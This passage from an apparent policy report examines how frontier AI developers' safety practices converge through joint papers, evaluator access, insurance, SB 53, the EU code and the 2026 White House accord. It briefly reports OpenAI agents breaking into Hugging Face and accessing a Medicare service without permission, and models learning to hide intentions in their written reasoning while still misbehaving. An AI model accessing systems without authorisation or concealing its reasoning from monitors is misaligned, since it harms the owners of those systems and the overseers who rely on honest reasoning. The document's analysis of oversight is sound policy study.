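Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, want evaluators whose access doesn't depend on developers' cooperation and whose funding doesn't come from developers. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. They also argue that the knowledge needed to evaluate frontier models accumulates only where companies build them. If so, legal independence won't be enough, because an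 evaluator with no contact inside the companies will fall behind.

### Papers that rivals write together

Researchers at competing companies can also turn a view into a norm by publishing it together. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions and still misbehave. They advised against strong penalties of this kind.

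That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, together with METR, Apollo and UK AISI, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They described models' written reasoning as a useful but fragile means of oversight, and asked developers to consider whether their training choices would damage it. Inside a company, staff can more easily argue for following this advice when senior people at its rivals have signed it too. Signatories also risk their reputations if their employer ignores it.

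The paper was not binding, and it appeared before the pressure on developers became severe. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who started the paper before they joined OpenAI, wrote in October 2026 that models were becoming harder to monitor. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to prevent this, including limits on designs that lead models to do less of their reasoning in readable text. A company can follow the advice on penalties and still adopt such a design.

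### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired all three around the start of October. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI brought it in to investigate how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no public details. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

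The three gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
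- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside, and that senior staff knew about his work with other companies.

The dismissed researchers also denied leaking information about OpenAI's newer models to the press. On 22 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had found disappearing messages in some of the researchers' chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

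The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages would make it hard for any company to check what its staff had shared, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But the researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which would make the limits hard for anyone to know.

Either account gives the remaining staff a reason to share less. People doing approved work with outsiders lost their jobs because they went too far, if OpenAI is right, or because the company punished behaviour it had accepted a month earlier, if the researchers are. An employee who doesn't know which is true will probably avoid an unscheduled call to METR, even if the rules allow it. Tentative warnings, such as a hunch that a test has stopped working, are the most likely to disappear, because few people would take a hunch through a formal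 approval process.

The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. The November protocols partly do this for the four assessors by listing approved contacts and providing a way to confirm what employees say. OpenAI was already finalising contracts with assessors in October, so the dismissals may not have shaped these terms. The protocols cover only people working on the assessments, and don't specify what an OpenAI researcher may discuss with a counterpart at Anthropic.

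## Pressure from insurers

Evaluators and safety researchers can influence a developer only as far as its managers let them. Insurers could have more leverage, because companies that sell to large businesses usually need liability cover. If the main insurers all demanded the same safeguard, developers would have to adopt it, even if they disagreed with one another's policies. Insurers have spread safety practices this way in several older industries, but so far they have put little pressure on frontier developers, who carry little cover against a catastrophe.

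### How an insurer changes what a client does

A company that sells an AI agent for handling refunds might want insurance against the agent's expensive mistakes. The insurer first inspects the agent, perhaps by hiring testers to try to trick it into paying out money, and bases the premium on the results. It may also set conditions, such as human approval for every refund above $500, and refuse to pay a claim if the company ignored them. It excludes losses it can't price, such as those from a fault in the underlying model that affects hundreds of clients on the same day.

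An insurer can learn things from its clients' claims that no single client could learn alone. If it covers 200 companies, it can see which safeguards the ones with few losses had in common, and ask every client for those safeguards at the next renewal. A practice can spread through an industry this way even if the clients never speak to one another.

Insurance also gives clients a reason to be less careful, since the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard, so that harm falls overall. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

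Car insurance offers some encouraging examples. American insurers set up an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, according to a study that Trout cites.

Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found a similar effect for underground fuel tanks in Michigan. When the state stopped paying for leaks out of a public fund, owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%. The study is good evidence that pricing by risk reduces leaks, but because it compares two kinds of insurance, it can't show whether insured owners take more care than uninsured ones.

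### What a discount is worth to a developer

Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. An insurer offering full cover would have to charge at least that much to avoid expecting to lose money. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.6% lowers the expected loss to $6 million a year, which justifies a discount of $4 million a year.

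Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). That is about $626 million a week, or roughly the amount of the discount every hour.

Real premiums are higher than the expected cost. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60% of what they collect, which would roughly double the discount. They also charge more for unfamiliar risks. Insurers told Trout they might want 6 to 10% of the maximum payout each year to cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk. The table assumes the safeguard always lowers the premium by 40%, in line with the risk.

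| Cover | Yearly premium | Discount for the safeguard | Time Anthropic takes to earn the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, at expected cost | $10 million | $4 million | 1 hour |
| $1 billion, at twice the expected cost | $20 million | $8 million | 2 hours |
| $2 billion, at 10% of the maximum payout | $200 million | $80 million | 21 hours |

A $4 million discount could still persuade a developer to add a cheap safeguard that doesn't delay releases. But if the safeguard delayed a release by a week and that cost Anthropic 1% of the week's revenue, the company would lose $6.3 million, more than a year's discount. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a model could hurt its competitive position. An insurer will have more influence over such decisions by refusing cover than by adjusting the price, provided the developer can't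 do without the cover.

### Losses larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns. If it has $1 billion in assets and causes $20 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $19 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

This weakens the company's incentive to be careful. With a 1% yearly chance of the $20 billion disaster, the expected harm is $200 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million. The safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.6% prevents $80 million of expected harm a year but saves the company only $4 million. If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, the company will leave it out.

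An insurer that covered the full $20 billion could offer a discount of $80 million. But the company has no reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because it would pay at least $200 million a year to insure against a loss of $10 million. Lawmakers therefore sometimes make insurance compulsory. Trout cites strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care over environmental damage, and that compulsory insurance can help.

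Trout had earlier treated this as the main problem with AI developers, and was surprised to conclude that it isn't. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a loss of that size. Anthropic and OpenAI might not have survived one in 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it now could. A disaster that cost several hundred billion dollars would still bankrupt Anthropic, but no insurer could cover that either.

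### Where frontier AI fails the conditions

Trout expects insurance to help most where companies are already careless for some reason other than a shortage of assets. Frontier developers fit this description well. Besides racing each other and sharing a reputation, they lose much of the benefit of their safety research to rivals who didn't pay for it, and founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident. The problem is worst for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. A developer whose chatbot gives bad answers loses customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix the chatbot. It has less commercial reason to prevent a model from escaping during testing, because the victims may never have bought anything from the company.

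Insurers must also be able to do something about the carelessness, and here frontier AI meets few of the conditions.

| What helps insurers reduce harm | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A few large clients, which make detailed inspections worthwhile | Yes |
| Large policies; those above about $100 million get the most attention | Rarely, and standard policies exclude many catastrophes |
| Past losses, or a danger that changes slowly | No |
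| Clear and stable rules on who is liable | No; there is almost no case law |
| Accidents rather than deliberate attacks | Partly; many of the feared disasters involve criminals |
| A specialist insurer, ideally one that its clients own | Not for catastrophes |
| Few competing insurers, so that each profits from its own safety research | Not for catastrophes |

Liability rules matter because an insurer pays for successful lawsuits, not for harm itself. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. An insurer can then save money by making its clients safer, or by helping them look careful and keep damaging records out of court. Strict liability makes the second approach less useful, because a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

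Negligence law also gives an insurer that covers a whole industry mixed incentives. Courts tend to judge a company against common practice among its peers. The insurer wants every client to reach that standard, but research that raised it would expose all of them to new claims. Trout concludes that such an insurer would improve the weakest safety practices but might resist advances beyond the best existing ones.

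Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more hopeful about negligence law. They point to a 1932 case in which an American court held a tugboat owner liable for having no working radio, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could likewise decide that all the leading developers had been careless. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, since a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. A developer that documents its safety work well should then face less liability and get insurance more easily.

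### The case for compulsory cover and a mutual

Trout proposes that governments require the few developers at the frontier to insure against a short list of named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating. It could not use a captive, which is an insurance company that covers only its own parent. Captives are common among large firms, but one owned by Google, for example, would have little reason to overrule its parent.

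No ordinary insurer is likely to offer this. Trout expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million, and suggests two alternatives. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its clients own, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies cover the risk jointly, at a higher price. Both types of nuclear insurer inspect plants, and the mutual factors safety ratings into its premiums.

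A mutual insurer would directly address the problem in the two-firm game, because each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents and would therefore want to inspect those rivals. The insurer could borrow engineers from its members, which have most of the relevant expertise, and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund alone. Trout also thinks that government backing would protect this cooperation from antitrust lawsuits.

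The small number of developers is a weakness as well as a strength. If three developers formed a mutual and shared every loss equally, a careless member would pay only a third of the cost of its own accident. The mutual would have to charge careless members more, so its members would have to agree on who was careless. They would also own the insurer that was supposed to restrain them. The requirement for a strong financial rating gives some protection against underpricing, but a rating agency would know even less about the models than the mutual did.

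Trout warns against a broader, weaker mandate that would require thousands of companies to each buy about $100 million of coverage for all kinds of AI accidents. Under such a mandate, insurers would compete on price, learn about the risk only as claims came in, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

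### Businesses that use AI

In late 2026 insurers are putting most of their pressure on businesses that use AI, mainly by refusing to cover claims involving it. A general liability policy pays when somebody sues a business over an injury or damaged property. Until recently most of these policies didn't mention AI, which left insurers exposed because courts tend to read unclear wording in the client's favour.

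In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No admitted insurer (one licensed by the state where it sells) offered a product to replace the missing cover. By September, thousands of general liability policies carried a standard exclusion from ISO, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading to professional liability policies too.

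Insurers have not settled on a common approach. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) reported that most policy wording still did not mention AI in September. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

An insurance exclusion for AI accidents does little by itself to make AI safer. It leaves the business with the whole risk, which gives it a reason to be careful, but many businesses don't know they have lost their cover. An insurer that will never pay for AI accidents also has no reason to inspect AI systems or study what goes wrong with them.

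Specialist cover works more like the refund example. AIUC, Armilla and Testudo sell it, as do large insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb. AIUC pairs its policies with audits against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. A company that wants to sell an agent to a cautious bank can use its AIUC-1 certificate and its cover as evidence that the agent is reliable.

These products could influence frontier developers indirectly if insurers charged less to cover agents built on safer models. But the policies Trout examined in 2025 covered only small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers. An insurer of refund agents cares whether a model invents company policies, but has little reason to ask whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

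### Developers of frontier models

Developers have trouble buying enough insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes people who said that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025. Another person said the amount was much lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers can't afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". An insurer can use other clients' premiums to help pay for a fire at one factory, but a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of clients at once.

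Some developers have therefore considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves, Econofact reports. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company has also promised some customers unlimited compensation for losses. Such promises move risk from businesses that use AI to the developer, which gives it a reason to prevent ordinary faults even without an insurer.

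Anthropic told investors in October that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident, and that the entire insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

A developer that pays its own claims has a strong incentive to avoid losses it can afford, but it has no outside insurer to inspect its work, compare it with its rivals' and refuse coverage. Pressure from insurers therefore can't explain why frontier developers' safety practices have become similar. The companies adopted their safety frameworks without needing them to get insurance, and those frameworks deal mostly with dangers that insurers exclude or have never priced.

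### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurance, which covers the cost of hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent for insuring a fast-changing digital risk. Insurers have sold it for decades, long enough to see whether they have improved their clients' security.

Insurers' clearest success is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Many cyber insurers now refuse to cover a company without it. The method was already well known, so insurers only had to spread it. They can also check easily whether a company uses it, but it is harder for them to tell whether an AI developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

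Trout also notes that in 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic, and then returned to normal.

Healthy profits are weak evidence of better security, because insurers also raised prices, capped payouts and excluded the worst attacks, all of which can increase profits. The 2017 figure makes insurers look even more successful than they were, because it leaves out much of the damage from NotPetya. The attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but much of that fell on property insurers who had never meant to cover hacking, including a $1.4 billion claim from the drug company Merck.

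Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurance will do little for AI safety. Cyber insurers struggled to judge how secure each client was, so they set prices largely by size and industry. They also damaged their own ability to learn from claims. After a breach, insurers often send in lawyers, who hire the technical investigators. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods had earlier found through interviews that these lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who could see the findings, because they feared a court would see them too. An AI insurer that handled incidents like this would stop lessons from reaching other developers.

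Trout concedes that pricing each developer's risk will be hard, but argues that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it is worth. AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent), just as cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication. Even crude prices could help. A premium that rises with the number of users makes rapid expansion more expensive, which matters if competition leads companies to release too much too soon. Government regulators would also lack the data to measure each developer's risk precisely.

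Some of the failures may also come from the structure of the cyber market. A cyber insurer with thousands of small clients can't afford to study each one closely, and if it finds a better safeguard, a competitor can offer a lower price to the client that adopts it. A single insurer covering a handful of developers, with billions of dollars at stake, would have neither problem. This is a fair reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, but no such arrangement exists yet. The AI insurance market currently has many competing insurers and small policies, much as the cyber market did.

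The cyber insurers' checklist may not transfer to AI either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally stands to benefit from this claim, because she runs a company that plans to supply insurers with better evidence. The figure is still plausible, because a control such as a second login code can't stop a model that misbehaves while doing work its owner assigned.

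Insurers also have a mixed record of preparing for disasters that haven't happened recently. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but many business interruption insurers had not considered one and lost heavily. Trout therefore wants any mandate to require the insurer to search systematically for new dangers. A mutual that borrowed its engineers from the developers might find this difficult, because the engineers would bring their employers' assumptions.

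## Government accords, laws and the planned standards authority

Unlike insurers, governments can impose a practice on developers that don't buy insurance. Officials know less about frontier models than the companies do, so they have mostly written the leading companies' existing practices into accords and laws that apply more widely. The companies then revise their policies to match the official wording, and other governments borrow it.

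METR proposed frontier safety frameworks, and the leading developers adopted them. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies then promised governments that they would each publish one. In 2025, California made frameworks a legal requirement and the European Union wrote a more demanding version. Australia announced its own plans in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had accessed a Medicare statistics service without permission. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers there would have to disclose their frameworks, submit models to third-party evaluation and report incidents, and a new regulator would enforce the rules.

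California's law omits an important promise the companies made at Seoul. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House. Nine other companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, signed later. They promised to have inside and outside testers examine models before release, protect unreleased weights, publish what their models could and couldn't do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Some of this was already normal at the leading companies. OpenAI, for instance, had used outside testers for GPT-4 and published a system card for it in March 2023.

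The signatories also promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later, so they had probably been planning it before they made the promise.

The commitments had no deadlines, auditors or penalties. An executive order that October required developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators used the same threshold in state legislation.

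### The Joint Commitment

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

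- technical controls, which "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, in the wording that Duball quotes, and keep them from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team that monitors whether models are safe
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews how well the company is complying

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Under the four commitments, each company polices itself with help from an auditor it hires. None of the commitments gives a company the right to inspect a rival, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other".

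The arrangement closely resembles how large American companies check their accounts, with management controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. This is consistent with DiMaggio and Powell's work, since an industry unsure how to show that it is safe has adopted a form that outsiders already trust. But financial auditors check a company's books against published accounting rules, and nobody has written equivalent rules for AI safety.

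| | 2023 commitments | Joint Commitment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 in the end | 6 |
| Subject | Testing, weight security, public reports, marking AI content and more | Control and oversight inside the company |
| Outside check | Outsiders test models and report flaws | The company hires an external auditor |
| Role for the board | None | A committee reviews compliance |
| Deadlines | None | From 31 December 2026 |
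| Penalties | None | None |

Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord. Their absence probably does little to weaken the shared minimum, at least on paper, since Microsoft's published policy has all nine of METR's common elements and Amazon's has eight. The accord's promise to hire an auditor may add more at xAI and Nvidia, which had promised less. xAI's policy had six of the elements and Nvidia's had five, and xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments.

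No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does nothing directly about the models that anyone can download from Moonshot AI or DeepSeek.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies' own survival was at stake if something went wrong. This is the shared-hazard argument, but in the two-firm game a shared hazard wasn't enough to keep either firm careful. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wanted legal liability and regulation instead, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that still left questions unanswered. Zuckerberg described it as "a start".

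### Deadlines without a common standard

The accord had no dates at first. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force started work that month and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It met all six signatories on 3 December, and they agreed on the timetable set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

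| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, who will check compliance |

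The sequence of deadlines is awkward because each company will hire its auditor a month before the standards the auditor would check are due. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so it may have little besides plans to review at its first meeting. The word "aim" comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

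Each company also sets these standards for itself. Suppose one company decides to review everything its AI agents do on its own computers, and another decides to review 1% of it. An auditor who checks only whether a company meets its own standard would pass both. The two companies would have converged on having an audit, but the share of agent activity they review would differ by a factor of 100.

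Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the controls are meant to monitor undefined "critical areas" and that the companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. The timetable also sets no date for completing or publishing an audit. This matters for the theory of why agreements fail, because an audit helps rivals hold each other to an agreement only if they learn what the auditor found.

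It's also unclear who counts as an auditor. An external auditor checks whether a company does what it has promised, while an outside evaluator such as METR tests what the models can do. The White House statement conflates the two when it refers to hiring "an external auditor to monitor model safety". A firm that certifies data centres could be good at checking whether a company keeps its promises without knowing how to test a model's capabilities.

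Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap in the accord a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if developers had to use accredited firms. The question is still a good one, because the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

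Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with all six companies through the Frontier Model Forum instead of contacting each one separately. This gives a private group a semi-official role. Unless they have joined since May, two of the six signatories, Nvidia and xAI, will deal with the government through a group they don't belong to.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the December meeting. The FTC enforces antitrust law, and his presence would make it awkward for the agency to object to safety deadlines that competitors agreed to in front of him, but private plaintiffs could still challenge them.

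### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year before the Joint Commitment, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment, incidents, internal governance and the risks of using its own models internally.

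Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would require what leading developers were already doing. Anthropic argued that without the bill, competition could tempt companies to disclose less. As in the two-firm game, a careful firm was asking for a rule that would also bind its rival.

The law can require companies to address topics that their safety policies had left out. Nvidia's policy had no capability thresholds in December 2025, the month before the law took effect. If Nvidia trains a model that the law covers, it will have to publish how it sets such thresholds and how it checks whether a model has crossed them.

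SB 53 is unusual because each company largely writes its own rules. The law requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the framework includes it. The developer may change the framework, but must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't applied. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Before 2026, the dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word, rather than whether it had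 broken the law.

A company's lawyers could unhelpfully conclude from this that it should promise less, and in vaguer terms. Anthropic instead limited its exposure by publishing a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. When it loosened that policy two months later, the California framework remained in place.

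SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include serious cyberattacks and help with nuclear weapons, so Anthropic's separate compliance framework deals with both. Anthropic dropped both from its better-known voluntary policy in February 2026.

Disclosures have nevertheless varied, as a Carnegie report documented in November 2026. The law's wording allows wide variation because it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, and a developer can meet that requirement even if its approach is thin.

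The fines are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Even if a fine of that size were certain, it would be far less than the $6.3 million cost of delaying a release by a week in the insurance example. The law probably works more through embarrassment and its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk than through the size of its penalties.

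### The European code

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of "general-purpose" models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole European market. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The act describes these duties only briefly, so the European Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice, with comments from around a thousand participants, including the developers. The code appeared in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with their duties, which apply whether or not they sign.

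Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but wasn't among the twelve companies whose policies METR had counted by December 2025. Under the code, it must write one for any model that poses systemic risk and give it to the Commission's AI Office.

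The two official texts are easiest to compare with the companies' own policies through METR's nine common elements.

| Element | Companies with it, out of 12 | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on use | 12 | Describe them | Required |
| Accountability | 12 | Describe governance | Assign responsibility for each risk |
| Plan for updating | 12 | Review every year | Assess every year |
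| Weight security | 11 | Describe it | Protect against outside thieves and insiders |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Describe them | Define tiers of risk |
| Testing schedule | 9 | Review results before release or extensive internal use | Also test at set points during development |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | None | Don't proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None | Don't proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
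| Drawing out full abilities in tests | 7 | None | Required |

California adopted the elements that nearly every company already had and left out most of those that companies tended to avoid. It omitted both kinds of halting rule, which constrain a developer most. The European code includes both, so it requires more of the weaker signatories than their own policies did, though each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

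Some clauses fairly clearly derive from developers' earlier practices. The European code requires developers to define tiers of risk, much as Anthropic's first policy did, and California's law mentions tiered thresholds as an option. California's transparency reports and the European "model reports" developed from the system card. But METR's list is not necessarily the source of every clause that matches it, since any sensible rule about dangerous technology would mention safeguards and name someone responsible.

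Government rules may also have influenced developers' practices. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Three months later, the European code listed harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI signed it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models, began after the law took effect. The timing of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's changes is consistent with government influence but doesn't prove it.

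European fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly revenue, or $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion. Even if the company saw only a 1% chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine would be $9 million, more than the $6.3 million cost of the week's delay.

Both texts use the amount of computing in training as a stand-in for danger, and a cheap but capable model can slip under the line. A common estimate of that amount is

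C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and D the number of pieces it learns from. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so C was about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is a third of the European threshold and about 3% of California's, for a model that came close to the best American ones of its day on many tests. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. California's law has no similar power, although it tells a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions.

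### Officials and companies drafting together

Laws and accords usually name a practice and leave the technical detail to others, and official bodies have begun to supply some of it. The UK AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* in October 2026. OpenAI had issued guidelines for training safety cases a month earlier, and the institute had promoted safety cases too.

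In the United States, developers have jointly edited a testing framework that the government hasn't published. Their input is useful because they know whether a test will take a week or six months and can spot a requirement that sounds sensible but measures nothing. But they also know which tests their own models would fail. As long as the draft and the edits remain private, outsiders can't tell whether the companies corrected mistakes or removed obligations.

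The government's testers may be losing some of their political independence. They work at a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre is supposed to be independent, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If developers suspect that test results depend on whom the White House favours, agreement on the tests will matter less.

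### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an organisation of their own to write the detailed standards. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a similar body, and argued that its success would depend on design choices they were making.

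Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the White House (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). By late September they had decided to go ahead without the government.

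The most detailed account of the plan comes from a Chinese financial news site, in 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The authority would:

- support safety testing by third parties before a model's release
- write rules for reporting incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice
- set qualifications for the independent auditors of models and companies

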